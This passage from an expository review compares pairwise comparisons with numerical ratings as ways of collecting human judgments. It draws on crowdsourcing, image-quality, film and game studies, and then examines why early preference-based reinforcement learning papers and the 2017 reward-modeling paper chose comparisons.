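A standard large-sample approximation suggests that the true boundary in the worked case is far lower than nine. When two items are close in quality, recording only which one seemed better keeps 2/π, or 64%, of the information in the perceived difference. But each comparison involves two items, so an item appears in 2n/d comparisons and only n/d ratings. Comparisons therefore have an error of about (π/4) · σ² · d/n, or 0.79 · σ² · d/n. With many items, the two formats are equally accurate when rating noise is about 0.9 times comparison noise. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because if people compared by silently rating both items, the ratio of rating noise to comparison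 noise would be 1/√2, or 0.71, and ratings would be more accurate.

The break-even ratio is higher when the items are easy to tell apart, because a comparison with an obvious answer gives little information about the size of the gap. It is lower if the budget is set in hours instead of answers. When a comparison takes 60% as long as a rating, labelers can make 1.7 times as many comparisons as ratings in the same time, and the break-even ratio in the worked case falls to about 0.7.

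Shah and colleagues used the theory to recommend trying both formats on a few items with known answers, estimating the noise in each, and using the bounds to choose between them. The first two steps are sensible, but the bounds are too far apart to help with the choice. Anyone who has collected the trial data could instead check which format gave the better estimates.

### Pooling the answers of five workers

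The researchers ran a check of that kind on three tasks. The other four were unsuitable because taglines and images had no correct answers, the circles were different for every worker, and the photograph pairs did not connect into a single set. In each of 100 runs, they drew five workers at random from each format, fitted that format's model to their answers, and compared the estimates with the truth using squared error and Kendall's tau. Squared error measures how far the estimated scores are from the true ones after rescaling. Kendall's tau measures only the order, and is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one unrelated to the truth.

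| Task | Squared error, comparisons | Squared error, ratings | Tau, comparisons | Tau, ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misspelled words | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.277 | 0.129 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.547 | 0.085 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.513 | 0.304 |

Comparisons produced the better order on all three tasks. A tau of 0.277 means that 64% of pairs are in the right order, and a tau of 0.129 means that 56% are.

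Ratings had slightly lower squared error than comparisons for misspelled words. The difference of 0.008 is negligible next to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.122 for comparisons and 0.207 for ratings in the 2014 version. The break-even calculation also predicts a near tie, because the misspelling task resembles the worked case: its answers are close to guesswork, and its estimated noise ratio is 0.9.

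Only the squared error for comparing distances is impressive. If the true scores were evenly spaced from −1 to 1, estimating zero for every item would give a squared error of about 0.4.

The distance result needs caution too. A tau of 0.085 means that the pooled ratings put only 54% of pairs in the right order. That fits the 46% error in the 2014 table but not the revised 20%, since five people who are each right 80% of the time should not do so much worse together. The pooled results are the same in both versions, so they may still reflect whatever produced the old figure. Alternatively, a few wild guesses may have distorted the averages, since workers could enter distances of any size.

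The rating model also does not correct for workers who guess consistently high or low. It averages the raw numbers for each item, so differences in calibration, which canceled out in the first set of results, affect the results when workers are pooled. Graham's group had standardized each worker's scores before averaging them. Shah and colleagues did not test whether that would have eliminated the difference in rank correlation.

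### Which pairs to compare

The theorem assumes that workers compare every pair equally often. Shah and colleagues also analyzed the case where workers compare only some pairs, which is usual for a large collection.

The set of comparisons can be drawn as a graph, with a point for each item and a line between any two items that workers compare. If the lines form a chain, the only way to compare the first item with the last is to add up the differences in between, and the errors add up too. The total squared error then grows at least as fast as d³/n, whereas comparing all pairs evenly gives d²/n. Two groups of items linked by only one comparison have the same problem, because everything known about one group relative to the other depends on that pair.

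A star, in which workers compare one central item with each of the others, achieves the same d²/n rate as comparing all pairs. So does a sparse expander, a network in which each item has only a few links but every large group is well connected to the rest. Shah and colleagues recommend sparse expanders when the budget is too small to cover every pair.

The rates leave out constant factors, which can matter in practice. In a simplified model where workers report how much better one item is than another, the relative errors of different layouts can be computed exactly. With 20 items and the same total number of comparisons, a chain has seven times the error of comparing all pairs evenly. Two groups of ten joined by one link have about four times the error, and a star has about twice the error.

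The researchers tested five layouts on Mechanical Turk, with 140 new workers for each of the circle, age and distance tasks. Comparing all pairs generally gave the lowest error and the chain the highest, as the theory predicts. They also extended the theory to workers who pick the best of several items. For a small fixed number of items per question, this changes the constants but not the rate, so the extension does not establish whether showing five translations is better than showing two.

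### A proof in favor of ratings

In a 2019 conference paper, Wang and Shah proved that ratings contain usable information beyond their order, which seems to favor ratings over comparisons. The proof holds for any miscalibration, as long as each reviewer gives better papers higher scores. It holds even if an adversary who knows which paper is better chooses the distortions.

The example of the lenient and strict reviewers worked because the score gap was larger when the better paper was ahead. The proof extends this to any two reviewers. If both reviewers scored both papers, the better paper would receive the higher total. Its leads under the two possible assignments of reviewers to papers therefore add up to a positive number, so if it is behind under one assignment, it is ahead by more under the other. Wang and Shah's rule picks the higher-scored paper with probability (1 + w)/2, where w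 rises from 0 toward 1 as the gap grows, for example w = gap/(1 + gap).

The rule has to involve chance because, with the lenient and strict reviewers, always picking the higher-scored paper would do no better than guessing. With many reviewers, taking the mean or median of each paper's scores can fail in the same way. Wang and Shah instead pair up the reviewers, apply the random rule to each pair, and take a majority vote. They also extend the method to ranking many papers when each reviewer scores two of them, assuming beforehand that every ranking is equally likely to be the true one.

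This does not contradict the Mechanical Turk results. Wang and Shah derive their rankings from the scores themselves, so by the data processing inequality the rankings cannot contain any extra information. Shah's earlier experiments asked separate people to compare, and their answers could be less noisy than sorted ratings. The 2014 model also assumes that everyone uses the scale in the same way, apart from random noise, while the 2019 proof allows any distortion of the scale and needs no assumption about how large the random noise is. Wang and Shah exclude quick crowd tasks from their argument and cite the 2016 article as the reason.

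The guaranteed advantage can also be small. In one of their simulations, true quality is random between 0 and 1, one reviewer reports it exactly, and the other adds a full point. With w = gap/(1 + gap), the rule picks the better paper about 55% of the time (calculated from their setup), versus 50% for guessing. If both reviewers are perfectly calibrated, the rule is right about 61% of the time, whereas choosing the paper with the higher score would always be right.

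## Film preferences, image quality and emotion labels

Because a person's taste in films has no correct answer, one way to test a labeling format is to ask the same person again later. The translation workshop had measured self-consistency only within a session, when labelers may still remember their first answer. A longer gap shows whether the judgment lasts.

### Films after fifteen days

Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Comparisons Instead of Ratings*, found that people's comparisons of films were almost 20% more stable over time than their ratings. They tested people twice, fifteen days apart, as they explain in *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons* (2011). More than 200 people took part in their studies altogether, so the repeat test probably involved fewer.

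The two formats largely agreed when someone preferred one film in a comparison, with their ratings reflecting that preference 92.5% of the time. When someone called two films equal, however, the ratings were equal only 42.7% of the time. Jones and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the rating scale. Their participants' comparisons sorted films into three to nine levels. A five-point scale would push a person with three levels to make distinctions they don't feel, and a person with nine would have to give the same grade to films they like differently. But the median was five levels, which fits a five-point scale well. People may also declare a tie when a difference seems too small to bother with, as Hui and Berberich's crowd workers apparently did, in which case the unequal ratings would reflect a real difference.

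Participants found comparisons easier but felt that ratings gave them more control. In one of the studies, fewer than half of the participants produced circular preferences during three minutes of comparing. Most of those who did had only one or two, and these usually included a tie.

The 20% advantage in stability is hard to interpret. If stability means the share of answers that stay the same, comparisons were more likely to match by chance because they had only three possible answers (better, worse or equal). Labelers who became stricter or more lenient would also change their ratings even if their preferences stayed the same. As with agreement between labelers, the fairer test is whether the order implied by the ratings stays the same.

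*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found 1,444 cases in which a member of the film site MovieLens had rated the same film twice, a median of three years apart. The two ratings were identical only 49% of the time, but the first and second ratings put pairs of a member's films in the same order 86% of the time. Chance would produce the same order half the time, so kappa for the order is about 0.72. For exact ratings it must be below 0.49, whatever the level of chance agreement. Members didn't compare films directly, so the figures don't show whether direct comparisons would have been even more consistent, but they do show that much of the instability in ratings disappears when only the order counts. Some or all of the 20% could therefore come from ignoring the numbers, which a researcher can do with existing ratings.

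Comparisons also become less stable when the choice is hard. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), people repeatedly faced the same moral choices between patients. Their answers were less stable in cases designed to be controversial, although only one case in the first study had an average stability below 90%. A stability figure for films must likewise depend on how close the films are in the viewer's opinion.

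### Ten paintings

Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 crowd workers judge ten popular paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with magnitude estimation, and by comparing all 45 pairs without ties. Each worker then saw the three resulting rankings, without being told which method produced each, and chose the one that best matched their preferences. Workers chose the ranking from comparisons 243 times, against 107 for stars and 98 for magnitude estimation. They tended to favor the method they had used last, but they chose the comparison ranking most often whatever the order.

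Ties were probably not the main problem with the star ratings. Rating ten paintings on five grades inevitably produces ties, but magnitude estimation allows any number of levels and did no better. The number of answers may matter more, since 45 comparisons can average out more noise than ten ratings, though the comparisons also took longer in total. Magnitude estimation was the slowest method per question, and many workers found it hard to settle on a scale.

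### Four ways to judge an image

Image quality is closer to the circles and piano notes in Shah's experiments, because people judge something they can see in front of them. Mantiuk, Tomaszewska and Mantiuk (2012), in *Comparison of four subjective methods for image quality assessment*, tested two kinds of rating and two kinds of comparison:

- Single stimulus: an observer saw an image for three seconds, then rated it excellent, good, fair, poor or bad.
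- Double stimulus: the observer saw the original and a processed version one after the other, then rated both.
- Forced choice: the observer saw two versions side by side, with no time limit, and picked the better one.
- Similarity judgment: the observer also marked how much better it was on a continuous scale, where zero meant no difference.

The researchers used ten photographs, each with three levels of compression and three levels of sharpening. Seventeen people did the rating experiments and eleven did the comparison experiments, each repeating the task on three different days. For the ratings, the researchers subtracted each version's rating from the original's and standardized the results for each person. For the forced-choice comparisons, a sorting algorithm chose the pairs, and each version's score was its position in the resulting order.

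They measured accuracy by effect size, which is the difference between two versions' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A less noisy method has a larger effect size and needs fewer repetitions to show that two versions differ. Forced choice had the largest effect size, significantly larger than that of either rating method. Similarity judgments fell in between and did not differ significantly from any other method.

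| Method | Repetitions needed, larger difference | Repetitions needed, smaller difference | Repetitions in 30 minutes | Total time, larger / smaller difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single stimulus | 38 | 66 | 32 | 36 / 62 min |
| Double stimulus | 27 | 36 | 17 | 48 / 64 min |
| Forced choice | 26 | 29 | 63 | 12 / 14 min |
| Similarity judgment | 26 | 48 | 40 | 20 / 36 min |

*A repetition is one observer's judgment of six versions of a photograph. The repetitions needed give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two compression levels (median over the photographs). Total times are calculated from the other columns.*

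By this calculation, forced choice took between a quarter and a third as long as single ratings. Part of the gap comes from the three seconds of compulsory viewing before each rating. A repetition of the rating task took about 56 seconds, of which at least 21 were compulsory viewing. Even without this viewing time, single ratings would have taken about 22 and 39 minutes, still well above forced choice.

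Other differences between the formats may have helped comparisons. Observers could see both images while choosing, but the image disappeared before they gave a rating. A forced-choice score also draws on several comparisons, while a single-stimulus score depends on only two ratings. The total times account for these extra comparisons, because they include every one the sorting algorithm requested. Mantiuk and colleagues found that sorting brought significant savings over comparing every pair when there were six or more versions.

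The extra question about how much better an image was slowed people down without making the results more accurate, much like the "definitely" buttons in the Microsoft study. All four methods ranked the images in almost the same order, so the advantage of forced choice was that it took less effort. This advantage was much smaller than the fourfold reduction in standard deviation that an earlier image study had reported. Mantiuk and colleagues warn that single ratings may become more efficient when the differences are easier to see.

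Because the researchers had standardized the ratings, differences in strictness between observers can't explain the result. It is some of the best evidence before 2017 that comparisons can be more precise than ratings, at least for small visible differences. Greater precision doesn't remove differences in taste, however. One observer liked moderately sharpened images, sometimes more than the originals, while another disliked them.

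### Which game was more fun

Comparing emotions also relies on memory, because a player experiences only one game at a time. In *Rating vs. Preference*, Yannakakis and Hallam (2011) report two experiments on how people felt about games they had just played. In the first, 76 children aged 8 to 10 played pairs of 90-second games on interactive tiles. They rated each game's fun from 0 to 10 in half-point steps, and after each pair they chose the one that was more fun. In the second, 36 adults played versions of a maze game with different camera views. They rated seven states, such as fun, frustration and anxiety, from 1 to 5, then said which game had produced more of each, or answered "both equally" or "neither".

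Participants played each pair of games in both orders, so the researchers could test for order effects, where the sequence of the items changes the judgment. For example, someone who prefers whichever game came second chooses a different game each time, which is a contradiction.

| Experiment | Contradictions, ratings | Contradictions, comparisons | Lean toward second game, ratings | Lean toward second game, comparisons |
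|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, fun | 48% | 34% | 38% | 10% |
| Adults, fun | 38% | 45% | 38% | 15% |
| Adults, all seven states | 31% | 35% | 9% | 11% |

*The ratings columns use inferred preferences, without ties. Random answers would produce 50% contradictions. The lean is the share of cases in which the second game won both times, minus the share in which the first did.*

The children's tendency to favor the second game was statistically significant for ratings but not for comparisons. This result depends on very few cases. The published figures for ratings fit a sample of 21, in which the second game was favored both times in nine cases and the first game in one. The figures for comparisons fit a sample of 59, in which the second game was favored both times in 13 cases and the first game in seven. By a rough calculation, the tendencies under the two methods differ by slightly less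 than two standard errors.

The rating sample is probably smaller because of ties. Children gave both games the same rating in 35 of 105 pairs, even with about twenty scores to choose from, and the analysis dropped those pairs. The order-effect figures for ratings and comparisons therefore cover partly different cases.

The adults' results are mixed. Ratings showed significant order effects for fun, challenge, boredom and relaxation, and comparisons showed none. But across all seven states, people contradicted themselves slightly less often with ratings, and neither format had a significant order effect overall. Participants also always rated both games before comparing them, so their comparisons may have reflected the ratings they had just given.

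As with films, the formats mostly gave the same order. Yannakakis and Hallam calculated agreement as the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, excluding ties. Their figures of 0.857 for the children and 0.744 for the adults correspond to match rates of 93% and 87%, although the text also gives a mismatch rate of 16.6% for the children.

### Converting ratings to ranks

Four years later, Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Ratings are Overrated!*, argued that researchers should largely replace ratings with rankings. Their reasons included order effects and differences in how people use a scale. They also objected to averaging ratings, because coding "moderately", "fairly" and "extremely" as 3, 4 and 5 treats the steps between them as equal when they may not be. For existing rating data, they recommended turning each person's ratings into a ranking and analyzing only the order.

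Converting ratings to rankings removes differences in scale use, but it also discards information. A player who rates three games 1, 2 and 5 gets the same ranking as one who rates them 3, 4 and 5. The ranking omits that the first player disliked two of the games and much preferred the third. Tied ratings give no order, so converting the children's ratings would leave a third of the pairs without a preference. Yannakakis and Martínez accept ratings for studies in which each person tries only one version of a product, but they also say that researchers must not compare ratings from different people, which leaves nothing to rank in such a study.

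Their evidence is weaker than the title suggests. For order effects and inconsistency, they rely heavily on the 2011 experiments, in which adults were no more consistent with comparisons than with ratings. They also cite a 2014 study by Martínez's group, which predicted people's emotional states from physiological signals and got more reliable results after converting ratings to ranks. But that study compared ranks only with ratings treated as unordered categories, so it doesn't show that ranks work better than numbers. They acknowledge a 2010 analysis by Norman, who found in one dataset that an ordinary correlation, which treats ratings as numbers, gave results similar to those of a rank correlation. They reply that this supports the statistical method but doesn't show that rating questionnaires are sound.

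Researchers can use ratings and comparisons together. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, built a single model that learns scores from both, and found that the combination can do better than either alone.

The emotion studies add little evidence that people report feelings more accurately by comparing items than by rating them. Their stronger argument is that people use rating scales differently, but converting each person's ratings to ranks guards against this as well as direct comparisons do.

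### Toxic comments and majority votes

People apply yes-or-no labels differently too. When several people judge whether an online comment is toxic, each has their own threshold, and a majority vote usually decides the label. In *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023) compared majority voting with asking people which of two items is more toxic. They turned the comparisons into scores with Elo, the chess rating system, which moves points from the loser to the winner, and moves more when the result is surprising.

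The test was mainly a simulation. Each simulated labeler weighted a comment's features differently and so perceived a different level of toxicity. For a yes-or-no label, the labeler checked that level against a personal threshold. For a comparison, the labeler needed no threshold but could not reliably separate two comments that seemed almost equally toxic. The researchers treated the population's average perception as the truth and scored the labels with F1, which penalizes both missed toxic comments and false alarms.

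Comparisons had higher F1 scores in most conditions where labelers differed, and careless labelers harmed their results less. Comparisons also amplified bias less. For example, if mentioning a minority group makes a comment seem slightly more toxic, the share of "toxic" votes might rise from 46% to 54%. With enough voters, that would flip the majority label from harmless to toxic but move a continuous score only a little. Narimanzadeh and colleagues note that comparisons don't remove the underlying bias.

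A simulation can show that comparisons help if people judge as the model assumes, but it can't show that people do judge that way. The baseline, a majority of yes-or-no votes, is also weaker than those in the other studies. A yes-or-no vote discards more detail than a five-point rating, and averaging ratings would also produce a continuous score, so an improvement over majority votes doesn't show that comparisons are better than ratings.

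## Reasons given for comparisons in reinforcement learning before 2017

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out actions and learns to collect as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, usually computed by a formula that a programmer wrote in advance. Starting in 2011, several groups replaced the formula with comparisons between behaviors, which is called preference-based reinforcement learning. These groups could have cited evidence that people compare more reliably than they rate, since by 2011 the Microsoft study was three years old and the translation workshop had used rankings for four years.

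Researchers could also have argued for comparisons by pointing out that reward formulas are hard to write. A programmer who wants a robot to walk gracefully has to express grace in terms of joint angles and speeds. That is a good reason to have a person judge the robot's behavior, but the person could just as well rate each walk from 1 to 10. The claim that comparisons are more reliable is a reason to prefer them to ratings, and it depends on studies of labelers.

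### Robot swarms

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011), in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, wanted to train swarms of small robots. One alternative to writing a reward is inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert demonstrates the task and software infers a reward that would explain the demonstration. But a person can hardly act as a robot in a swarm, and usually doesn't know what each robot should do for the swarm to succeed. Akrour and colleagues therefore had the robot demonstrate. The expert ranked each new behavior against earlier ones, software fitted a score to the rankings, and the robot searched for a behavior with a higher score.

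They explained that the expert only needs to know which behavior gets closer to the goal, not how to reach it. This is an argument against demonstrations but not against ratings, which would also spare the expert from demonstrating anything. None of the 29 works in their bibliography, which cover robotics, optimization and machine learning, is a study of ratings versus comparisons.

No person took part in the experiments either. In one, a formula compared robots by how close they came to the end of a maze or how soon they reached it, and counted small differences as ties. With a learned score, the robot reached the end after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the researchers used the preferences directly. Because the preferences were computed, they had none of the drift or disagreement of human judgments.

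Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, tried to reduce the number of questions. The expert now compared each new behavior only with the best one so far, so 30 behaviors required 29 comparisons instead of all 435 pairs. The software also chose which behavior to show. It scored behaviors by a weighted sum of the time the agent spent in different states, and each answer ruled out some sets of weights. The value of asking about a new behavior was then roughly

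average, over the remaining weights, of max(score of the new behavior, score of the best so far)

Suppose two equally likely sets of weights remain, and the best behavior so far scores 3 under both. One new candidate scores 3.5 under both, and another scores 5 under one set and 1 under the other. Asking the expert about the first candidate has an expected value of 3.5. Asking about the second has an expected value of (5 + 3)/2 = 4, because the expert will keep the old behavior if the second candidate turns out worse. The software would therefore show the expert the second candidate.

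The researchers tested this on two simulated problems, driving an underpowered car up a hill and choosing drug doses for cancer patients. After about 15 comparisons, the method matched inverse reinforcement learning, which had started from a full expert demonstration. Formulas again supplied the answers, so the result shows how much an algorithm can learn from a few one-bit answers, but not whether people give those answers more reliably than ratings. The researchers described preference learning as "allegedly less demanding for the expert than inverse reinforcement learning", but cited no evidence on how hard experts find either.

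### What the expert has to know

A third paper, *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014), lists what different methods require of the expert, in decreasing order of expertise: assigning a reward to every state, demonstrating a solution, correcting the agent's attempt, and ranking two attempts. *Interactive Robot Education*, a poster by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, has a shorter list and calls comparing two behaviors the "least demanding alternative". Neither list includes rating a finished attempt, which would require no more skill in programming or demonstrating than ranking does.

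The 2014 paper did not assume that people compare reliably. Much of it was about coping with their mistakes. In its model, z is how much better one behavior is by the user's own standards, and δ is the gap below which the user can err:

P(user picks the better behavior) = (δ + z) / 2δ, for z between 0 and δ

If δ is 1, the user is right 75% of the time when z is 0.5, and always right when z is 1 or more. The Bradley-Terry model allows a small chance of error however large the gap. In simulations, users made more mistakes when the software underestimated their competence. The software then learned more slowly and kept showing them poor behaviors that were hard to tell apart.

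Akrour and colleagues also tried to reduce fatigue by showing one behavior at a time, which the user compared with their memory of the best earlier one. This removes the side-by-side view that may have helped comparisons in Mantiuk's image study. Research on labelers could have informed that choice, but the paper cites no studies that compare ratings with pairwise judgments.

### Short clips

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, also began with the problem that behavior can be hard to demonstrate, for example with complex robots. They wanted to spare the expert the long demonstrations in Akrour's first paper, so their expert would see two short runs from the same starting point and say which was more like the target behavior. Most runs lasted 10 or 20 time steps, and a simulated bicycle ride lasted 300, still only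 a few seconds. The researchers called such pairs "an intuitive and manageable object for experts to assess".

In the experiments by Wilson and colleagues, a program that knew the target behavior answered the questions in place of an expert. It made random errors, more often when the two runs were about equally close to the target. The errors followed a normal distribution, as in Thurstone's model, but Wilson and colleagues took the formula from a 2005 machine-learning paper by Chu and Ghahramani. Their 17 references include no studies that test ratings against comparisons.

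Their experiments tested which questions to ask. On the hill-climbing car task, it took more than 500 random questions to match 50 well-chosen ones. The random questions often showed two nearly identical runs. The researchers expected people to find such pairs hard to compare too, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) states that preferences between behaviors are "intuitive for humans to provide". Its citations for this claim include the 2011 paper by Akrour's group and the 2012 paper by Wilson's group, both of which used simulated experts.

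### The price of a patient's death

Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, objected to numerical rewards themselves. They cited a 2009 study in which software learned to choose chemotherapy doses. The study's reward formula needed four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues called the −60 arbitrary, and the 2009 study had noted that such choices strongly influenced the results.

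They compared courses of treatment instead. If a patient survived one course and died under another, the first was better. If the patient survived both, the better course had to be at least as good on both peak toxicity and final tumor size. When one course was less toxic and the other left a smaller tumor, the software recorded no preference. Unlike a tie, this doesn't imply that the two courses are equally good.

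A simulator applied this rule, so no doctor or patient compared anything. The learned policy led to a lower death rate than four fixed doses or random dosing. The researchers did not test it on this problem against a method that learns from numerical rewards, so the result shows that the approach can work but not that it works better than such a method.

The objection to arbitrary numbers also applies to some uses of ratings. If doctors rated outcomes from 1 to 10 and the software added up the ratings, someone would still have to decide how many points to deduct for a death. Yannakakis and Martínez later made a similar point about averaging questionnaire answers. This problem concerns what the numbers mean rather than how noisy they are, so it would remain even if every doctor always gave the same outcome the same rating.

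The main example of human feedback in the paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues consists of ratings. Annotators of published chess games mark moves with six symbols, from ?? for a blunder to !! for an excellent move, and use other symbols to show which side stands better. Fürnkranz and colleagues proposed inferring preferences from these ratings. For example, a position in which White has the upper hand is better for White than an equal one, even if nobody can say by how much. They described preferences as more natural and easier to obtain than ratings in many applications, but their long bibliography lists no experiments that compare the two formats.

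The difficulty of writing reward functions remained a standard reason for learning from comparisons. *Model-Free Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes preference-based learning as one way to avoid coding a reward by hand.

### A gallery for graphics artists

*Active Preference Learning with Discrete Choice Data* (Brochu, de Freitas and Ghosh, 2007), a computer graphics paper that preference-based reinforcement learning later drew on, argues that people compare better than they rate. It describes a program to help artists design the surfaces of simulated objects. An artist knows what a surface should look like but has to set parameters such as the "Fresnel reflectance coefficient", whose effects interact. The program shows two images, and the artist chooses the better one. It fits a version of Thurstone's model to these choices, then shows the image with the largest expected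 improvement over the best so far.

Brochu and colleagues decided against asking people for numerical ratings. They wrote that ratings often have problems with validity and reliability, and that a person's scale can drift over time. They also wrote that people "excel at comparing options" and that comparisons give more robust results with less mental effort. Search and translation researchers were testing the same arguments at about that time.

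The evidence they cited came from outside reinforcement learning. They cited a statistics textbook by Siegel and Castellan for the claim about drift, a 2006 economics paper by Kingsley on paired-comparison experiments for the claim about people's skill at comparing, and Kendall's book on rank correlation for the claims about robustness and effort. They did not mention anchoring, in which the first items a person sees influence how they use the scale afterward.

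Their user study could not test the claim, because everyone in it made comparisons. Five people looked for a given image among 38 materials by repeatedly choosing which of two images was more like it. They needed 8.6 choices on average when the program selected images for the largest expected improvement, and about 18 when it showed the images it was least certain about or spread its selections across the range of materials. Selecting images by expected improvement roughly halved the number of choices, but it might have helped with ratings too.

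Akrour and colleagues cited this paper by Brochu and colleagues in all three of their own. In 2011 they mentioned its optimization method as unsuitable for their problem, and in 2012 they described the method in detail. In 2014 they wrote that, to their knowledge, Brochu and colleagues were the first to study this kind of interaction. They explained that the artist was involved because no computable formula describes a good-looking image, but they left out the paper's argument about drift and reliability.

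The 2014 paper also cites a 2010 follow-up by Brochu's group on animation design, again for a technical point: a few comparisons from one user are too little data to tune the statistical model accurately, which worsens its estimates of the user's preferences. The graphics work thus gave these papers a method of choosing questions and a warning about that method's limits. Akrour and colleagues may well have found the argument about ratings convincing, but they did not use it to justify their own design.

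### Links to search research

Dueling bandits are a second possible route, since they grew out of search. In a method Yue and Joachims proposed in 2009, a search engine slightly alters its ranking formula and mixes the results of the old and new versions. If users click more on the new version's results, the engine moves the formula in that direction and repeats the process.

The 2009 paper uses the clicks of many users to evaluate each change, without asking them any questions. Because clicks reveal only relative preferences, as Joachims had argued, a method that learns from them has to use comparisons whether or not people are good at rating pages. Akrour and colleagues cited the paper as an example of interactive learning in search but did not mention the evidence on labelers.

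Two other links to Joachims are more direct. In 2011 and 2012, Akrour's group fitted its scores with software based on his ranking SVM. The calculation was much the same as in web search, but it used preferences between robot behaviors instead of web pages. In 2013, Joachims coauthored a paper with Jain and Saxena on learning preferences for the movements of robot arms. Users of that system could re-rank the movements it suggested or correct one directly.

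The claim about reliability was also familiar elsewhere in machine learning. Nowak stated in workshop slides from January 2013, *Statistical Learning and Optimization Based on Comparative Judgments*, that people are much more reliable and consistent at comparing than at giving numerical ratings. He cited a 1995 study by Bijmolt and Wedel and the review by Stewart and colleagues of how people judge simple quantities. The researchers who trained agents may have known this literature without citing it, but their stated reasons for using comparisons did not depend on people being better at comparing than at rating.

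### Scores in the same years

Other groups trained agents from scores. The best known system is TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person gives feedback while watching the agent, and TAMER learns to predict that feedback for each action. Because people take a moment to react, TAMER spreads each piece of feedback over the agent's last few actions. Akrour and colleagues attributed the same motive to TAMER and to Fürnkranz's comparison-based work, which was to extend reinforcement learning beyond predefined numerical rewards.

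Wilson's experiments used a simulated expert, while TAMER's used feedback from real people, as Christiano, Leike and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). Some researchers continued to work with scores, including Daniel and colleagues in 2014 and El Asri and colleagues in 2016, while others worked with comparisons. Christiano and colleagues chose which pairs to ask about based on how uncertain their software was, and described this as similar to the approach Daniel's group had used with scores.

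None of the papers on comparisons discussed here tested its format against ratings. The table shows the reasons they gave instead.

| Work | Question and source of the answers | Stated reason for comparisons | Evidence cited that people compare better than they rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brochu and colleagues, 2007 | Which of two images is better? (real users) | Ratings drift, and comparing is easier and more robust | Two statistics books and an economics paper |
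| Akrour and colleagues, 2011 | How does a new behavior rank against earlier ones? (simulated) | Experts cannot demonstrate the behavior | None |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Is a new behavior better than the best so far? (simulated) | Experts can neither write a reward nor demonstrate | None |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Which of two short runs is more like the target? (simulated) | Demonstrating is hard, and short runs are easy to assess | None |
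| Fürnkranz and colleagues, 2012 | Which of two treatments is better? (simulated) | Numerical rewards are often arbitrary | None |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2014 | Is a new behavior better than the best one remembered? (simulated in benchmark tests) | Ranking takes less expertise than writing rewards or demonstrating | None |

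## Why the 2017 reward-modeling paper used comparisons

Unlike most earlier researchers who trained agents from comparisons, Christiano and colleagues gave the consistency of human judgments as their main reason for using them. They presented this as their own observation, so it is hard to tell whether a decade of research on labelers influenced their choice.

An agent may need thousands of hours of experience, far more than anyone can watch. The team, from OpenAI and DeepMind, therefore trained a reward model on a small number of human judgments and let the agent learn from the model's predictions, so people judged less than 1% of what the agent did. The team wanted a method that non-experts could use, that would scale to large problems, that needed little feedback, and that would work when people can recognize good behavior but not demonstrate it. A reward model trained on ratings could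 meet all of these goals, so the goals don't explain why the team chose comparisons.

### Pairs of short clips

Labelers watched two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, up for a tie, or down for "can't tell". Each answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers used 700 answers (35 to 60 minutes of labeling) to train each simulated robot and 5,500 answers (up to five hours) to train an agent on each Atari game.

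On the standard tasks, most of the labelers were contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm. For one robot, they were told to look first for movement of its center to the right and to break ties by height. Atari labelers had to play the game for five minutes before judging any clips. These instructions left much less room for disagreement than a search query like "binghamton". One of the researchers did the labeling for two of the robots, and the researchers supplied all the feedback for new behaviors that had no standard reward, such as a backflip.

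The two clips almost never started from the same situation. Christiano's team otherwise closely followed the way Wilson and colleagues asked questions, but Wilson's expert saw two runs from one starting point. In the 2017 paper, one clip might show an agent in trouble because of an earlier mistake. Christiano's team instructed Atari labelers to ignore how the agent had got there and to judge only what happened in the clip. This makes the task more like judging each clip separately and then checking which did better, and less like comparing two versions of a photograph, where an observer can look for the difference directly.

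The researchers also had to choose a clip length. Longer clips were more useful per clip but less useful per frame. Christiano and colleagues report in the conference version that cutting clips below one or two seconds saved hardly any labeling time. In the preprint, they explain that people needed a while to understand what was happening. Rating a single clip might have been quicker than comparing two, because the labeler would have had only one situation to understand, but the researchers did not report rating times.

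### Fitting the reward model

The reward model was a neural network that predicted a reward for each time step. The sum of those predictions over a clip is the clip's score, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into P, the probability that a labeler prefers one clip to the other. Training adjusts the network to make the following loss as small as possible:

loss = −Σ [ μ(A) · ln P(A preferred to B) + μ(B) · ln P(B preferred to A) ]

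The sum runs over all the answers except the "can't tell" ones, which the researchers discarded. If the labeler chose A, μ(A) is 1 and μ(B) is 0. For a tie, both are 0.5.

Suppose clip A has a score of 3 and clip B has a score of 2, so the model gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The loss is 0.31 if the labeler chose A, 1.31 if the labeler chose B, and 0.81 if the labeler judged them tied. Equal scores would reduce the loss for a tie to 0.69.

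Counting a tie as half a vote for each clip has the same effect on average as the coin flip that Carterette and colleagues used, without the added noise. Hui and Berberich found that people hardly agree on when two items are close enough to call equal, and half votes also reduce the effect of that disagreement. If one contractor declares ties on close pairs and another chooses each clip about half the time, the reward model learns roughly the same thing from both.

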